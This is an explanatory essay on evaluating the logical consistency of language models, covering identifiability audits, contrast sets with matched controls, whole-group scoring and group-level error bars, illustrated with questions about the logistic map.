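The first version also scored whole dialogues, in which a model answered several related questions in turn. Dialogue accuracy ranged from 53.1% for GPT-4 with chain of thought to 75.5% for LLaMA-3 without it. If a dialogue counts as correct only when every answer is correct, much of the drop from above 90% is expected. A model with 92% accuracy and independent errors would get every answer right in only 72% of four-question dialogues. The lower scores would then be evidence of incoherence only to the extent that they fall below such a baseline.

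## What a test must contain to detect each failure

ChaosBench-Logic v2 includes paraphrases and changes of parameter, but its scores never compare one answer with another, so a low score could come from any of the three failures. Luo and colleagues offer a way to find such gaps before any model takes the test, which they call an identifiability audit. It has three steps:

1. List the ways a model might behave. Each is a policy, a rule that fixes the response to every question.
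2. List the observations that the test collects.
3. Take every pair of policies that should get different scores and check whether both would produce the same observations. If they would, the two policies collide.

They prove that a test can identify a property, such as responding correctly to every change, exactly when no two policies that differ in that property collide. If two such policies collide, they give the same responses on the test, so any scoring rule gives them the same score and is wrong about at least one. If none collide, all policies that produce a given set of responses share the same value of the property, and a scoring rule can report that value.

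### Seven policies and 36 observations

Luo and colleagues applied the audit to logic problems with the answers TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN. Each problem has three versions: the original, one with an answer-changing edit and one with an answer-preserving edit. The model replies with the letter A, B or C, and there are six ways to assign the letters to the answers. The evaluator reads the reply either from the text or from the model's probabilities. This gives 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 observations per problem.

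| Policy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ideal updater | Always correct |
| Target inertia | Correct on the original, then repeats that answer after any edit |
| Any-edit reactor | Changes its answer after any edit |
| Fixed-label responder | Always gives the same letter |
| Mapping shortcut | Correct only under some assignments of the letters |
| Two readout policies | Correct only under one way of reading the reply |

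All seven policies give the same response to the original question, so a test containing only that question cannot distinguish them. This is limited evidence against ordinary benchmarks, because the audit considers only one original question and the fixed-label responder's letter happens to be correct for it. A benchmark with many questions, some TRUE and some FALSE, would expose that responder through a TPR or TNR of 0.

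The full 36 observations separate all seven policies from one another. Telling the ideal updater from the other six takes only two, and 26 of the 630 possible pairs work. Every such pair combines a written reply after the answer-changing edit with a probability reading after the answer-preserving one. In one of these pairs, the written reply exposes target inertia, the fixed-label responder, the mapping shortcut and one readout policy. The probability reading exposes the any-edit reactor and the other readout policy. (The paper describes both readout policies as failing on written replies, but its results fit only if one of them fails on probabilities instead.)

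Luo and colleagues also call variety in the letters essential, although two observations use at most two of the six assignments. When they removed that variety, they kept an assignment under which the mapping shortcut makes no errors. A better-chosen assignment would have exposed the shortcut. The result also depends on the list of policies, since an unlisted fault could pass both observations.

### How the policies match the three failures

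The **fixed-label responder** corresponds to prior collapse, but it always gives the same letter, whatever that letter means. A model with prior collapse may instead favor FALSE, whichever letter stands for it. This preference is also usually partial. LLaMA 3.1-8B, for example, still answered TRUE to about a fifth of Thomas's questions.

The **any-edit reactor** corresponds imperfectly to paraphrase inconsistency. Real models change their answers after only some rewordings, and the answer-preserving edit in this audit adds an unrelated fact instead of rewording anything.

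**Target inertia** corresponds to ignoring a parameter, except that the policy always answers the original question correctly. Model C, the imaginary model that calls the logistic map chaotic whatever the value of r, fits this description only if the original question has r = 3.9. If the original has r = 3.2, C's answer is wrong before the edit and right after it.

Real models can also mix behaviours. Luo and colleagues included a policy that sometimes changes its answer when an edit changes the correct one, and sometimes repeats its old answer. The audit could distinguish this policy from the seven fixed policies but could not recover the exact mixture.

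### What two small models did

The first trial with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced 576 sets of three answers, one for each version of a problem. The models answered the original problem correctly in 232 sets. In those sets, they kept their answer after 91.8% of the edits that preserved the correct answer, but gave the new correct answer after only 16.8% of the edits that changed it.

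That looks like target inertia, but a model that rarely answers UNKNOWN would produce the same pattern, because every answer-changing edit in this trial made UNKNOWN the correct answer. Luo and colleagues therefore ran a second trial with 48 problems, balanced across all six possible changes between TRUE, FALSE and UNKNOWN.

In the balanced trial, accuracy on the original questions was 0.620 (95% interval 0.600 to 0.642). Selective response, which requires the right answer to all three versions, was 0.324 (0.304 to 0.345). A second set of problems with different vocabulary gave 0.646 and 0.331. If errors were independent, a model that got each version right 62% of the time would have a selective response of 0.62³, or 24%. The observed 32% is higher, so it is not by itself evidence of a separate failure to respond to changes. The breakdown in the first trial is more informative, although it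 relies on UNKNOWN.

Invalid replies also affected the first trial. The models had only eight tokens for a written answer, and 140 of Llama's 144 written sets were invalid, compared with 5 of 144 when the evaluators read its probabilities. The two methods agreed in all 394 cases where both gave a valid answer, so the invalid replies were a failure of format, not logic. They also undermine the trial's strictest result, that neither model passed all 36 observations on any problem. Llama could not have passed any problem, because passing required six valid written sets for the same problem and it had only four in total. The balanced trial avoided invalid replies by allowing only permitted labels, but it too tested only direct answering.

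### From contrast sets to controlled edits

An original question paired with a version that changes its answer is a small contrast set, the format that Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2020. They credit the idea to minimal pairs in linguistics, which are two words that differ by one sound and have different meanings. They recommend that the people who built a dataset write the edits themselves, without checking which ones fool a particular model. For many datasets, producing about a thousand edited questions took roughly a person-week.

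Their consistency score, the share of sets that a model gets fully correct, also needs to be compared with the score that independent errors would produce. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, RoBERTa was right on 86.1% of the original questions and 71.1% of the edited ones. A set had nearly six questions on average, so independent errors would leave about 17% of sets fully correct. The actual figure was 59.0%, so the errors were concentrated in certain sets. On the photograph questions, the model LXMERT got 30.1% of sets fully correct, close to the roughly 27% expected from its accuracy.

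To check whether the edited questions were harder, Gardner and colleagues answered questions from four of the datasets themselves. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the edited versions, while the models' scores on those datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points.

A model that changes its answer after any edit can still pass a contrast set made up only of answer-changing edits. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model, changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead reworded one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Without this control, the first result would look like sensitivity to gender.

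Any edit that changes a question's meaning also changes its words, and a model may react to the words. The size of the edit matters too. On one medical question, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when 5% of the tokens were reworded, and 14% when 60% were. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a control of similar size.

They also tested an edit that should change the answer. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the patient's gender changed 87% of Llama's answers, 84 points more than a matched rewording did. This difference is more informative than the 87% alone. If a model changed its answer after 60% of answer-changing edits but also after 50% of rewordings, only the 10-point gap would be evidence that it responds to the new information.

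A control can also be too strict. Yang and colleagues reanalysed an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. They had 100 case descriptions and applied a strict correction for multiple tests, so they could have missed modest effects. Rewordings that accidentally change the meaning also make a real effect harder to detect.

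Thatikonda and colleagues made swaps of logical operators that changed the answer, as well as the answer-preserving swaps described earlier, so their two kinds of edit are closely matched. The models reasoned in writing before answering. On FOLIO, a logic dataset with three possible answers, Gemma3-27B's accuracy rose by 3.6 points after answer-preserving edits and fell by 23.3 after answer-changing ones. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by almost as much after answer-changing edits, 22.7 points, but it gave the old answer in only 15.9% of those cases, compared with 27.5% for Gemma. Thatikonda and colleagues suggest that Qwen had trouble with the reasoning rather than falling back on the original answer.

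A yes/no test cannot show why a model fails after an edit that changes the correct answer. If the model was right before the edit and wrong after it, it must have given the same answer both times, whatever the cause.

### A test with six questions per group

The following group of questions combines these requirements. It contains an original question, two rewordings, a reversed-polarity version (which asks about the opposite property), a version with a small change in r that preserves the answer, and a version with a larger change that alters it. Changing r from 3.2 to 3.3 is a closer control for changing it to 3.9 than a rewording would be, because it also changes the number but the population still alternates between two values.

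Models A, B and C are the imaginary models from the first section. A always answers FALSE, and C ignores r. B, now defined more exactly, works out the right answer but gives the opposite one whenever a question begins with "Does".

| Question | Correct | A | B | C | Competent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the logistic map chaotic at r = 3.2? | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| At r = 3.2, is the logistic map chaotic? | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
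| Does the logistic map behave chaotically when r is 3.2? | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | FALSE |
| Is the logistic map non-chaotic at r = 3.2? | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE |
| Is the logistic map chaotic at r = 3.3? | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE |
| Is the logistic map chaotic at r = 3.9? | TRUE | FALSE | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE |
| Correct answers | | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

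The reversed question distinguishes A from C. Each gives the same answer at r = 3.2 and r = 3.9, but only C changes its answer when the question is about the opposite property.

The wording "non-chaotic" avoids the ambiguity of questions with "not". In the study by Hasan and colleagues, 25 of 29 models did better when the negation was a prefix, as in "incorrect". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not".

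One group is weak evidence, because a model can produce any pattern of six answers by luck. Suppose the full test has 100 groups, all about systems known for being chaotic. The original answer is FALSE, as above, in half of the groups and TRUE in the other half. The next table shows how often each model, and a coin-flipper, behaves as it should in each comparison.

| Model | Accuracy | All three wordings agree | Reversed form changes answer | Small change in r keeps answer | Larger change in r changes answer | Whole groups correct |
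|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always FALSE | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B: depends on wording | 83% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| C: ignores r | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Competent | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A, C and the coin-flipper have the same accuracy, but the four comparisons give each model a different profile. The comparisons use the answer key only to determine which edits should change the answer. They cannot replace accuracy, because a model that always gave the opposite of the correct answer would pass all four.

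### Scoring a whole group at once

The last column gives credit only when all six answers are correct. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of scoring as giving each group the score of its worst answer. The expected score for random guessing falls from 50% to 25% with pairs of yes/no questions, and to (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, with groups of six.

A constant responder scores 0 only because every group contains both TRUE and FALSE answers. If the groups contained only the three wordings, A would be right on every group whose answer was FALSE and score 50%, while the coin-flipper would score 12.5%. All-or-nothing scoring of paraphrases alone therefore favors a model that gives the same answer to every question.

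Group scores also depend heavily on group size, as *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) shows with a reading test. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 69.5% to 63.9% as groups grew from three questions to six, while the share of groups it answered fully correctly fell from 34.8% to 9.0%. Group scores are therefore comparable only between groups of the same size.

The group score can also hide differences between failures. A, B and C all score 0, although B answers 83% of the questions correctly and needs a different remedy from the others. An evaluator should report the separate comparisons as well.

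### Why the margin of error must use whole groups

The test has 600 questions in 100 groups of six, and a model's answers within a group are not independent. Model C, for example, gets five out of six right in half of the groups and one out of six in the rest. Treating its 600 answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.25/600), or 2.0 percentage points. Treating each group as one observation instead gives 3.3 points, because the 100 group scores have a standard deviation of one third.

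*GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula for this effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same group being correct. For model C, ρ is 1/3, so the design effect is 2.67, and its 600 answers carry as much information about its accuracy as 225 independent ones. That is not far above the 196 needed to detect an MCC of 0.2. The effect is reversed for model A, whose errors are spread more evenly across groups than they would be by chance, so the usual calculation overstates its margin of error.

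*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared the two calculations on real benchmarks, using models from Anthropic. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. On MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

A simple remedy is to resample whole groups. The evaluator draws 100 groups at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does this, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to paraphrases. If several groups concern the logistic map, the evaluator should resample whole systems instead, because a single error about the map may make a model fail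 all of those groups.

Resampling needs enough groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals can fail on small tests even when they allow for grouping. Resampling also can't measure the uncertainty around a score of 0. Model A gets no group fully right, so every resample also gives 0 and the interval has no width. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6%, which is too high to rule out coin-flipping.

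### Faults this test would still miss

A model that uses the rule "chaotic above 3.57" would get all six questions right, because none of them uses a value inside a periodic window. It would get a question about r = 3.83 wrong, because that value is inside one.

A clue shared by the whole group can also help a model pass. Elazar and colleagues found this with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", where the model must decide what "it" refers to. When they deleted both nouns, which makes the question unanswerable, a RoBERTa model still got 40% of pairs fully right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. An evaluator could run a similar check by deleting the value of r. No model should then do well on both r = 3.2 and r = 3.9.

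The test cannot show whether Model A is biased toward the word "FALSE" or toward the negative verdict the word expresses. Distinguishing the two would require using letters as answers, as in Huang's work on verdict attachment.

Thomas acknowledges that a TRUE/FALSE format cannot distinguish correct reasoning from correct guessing. Whole-group scoring makes passing by luck unlikely, but a model that has memorised the behaviour of the logistic map at common values of r would still pass. Using less familiar systems, with answers that the evaluator has computed, would make memorisation less likely.

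Mistakes in the answer key, like faulty rewordings, lower whole-group scores more than they lower per-question accuracy. If 2% of the labels were wrong at random, about 11% of the groups would contain at least one wrong label, and a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 89%.
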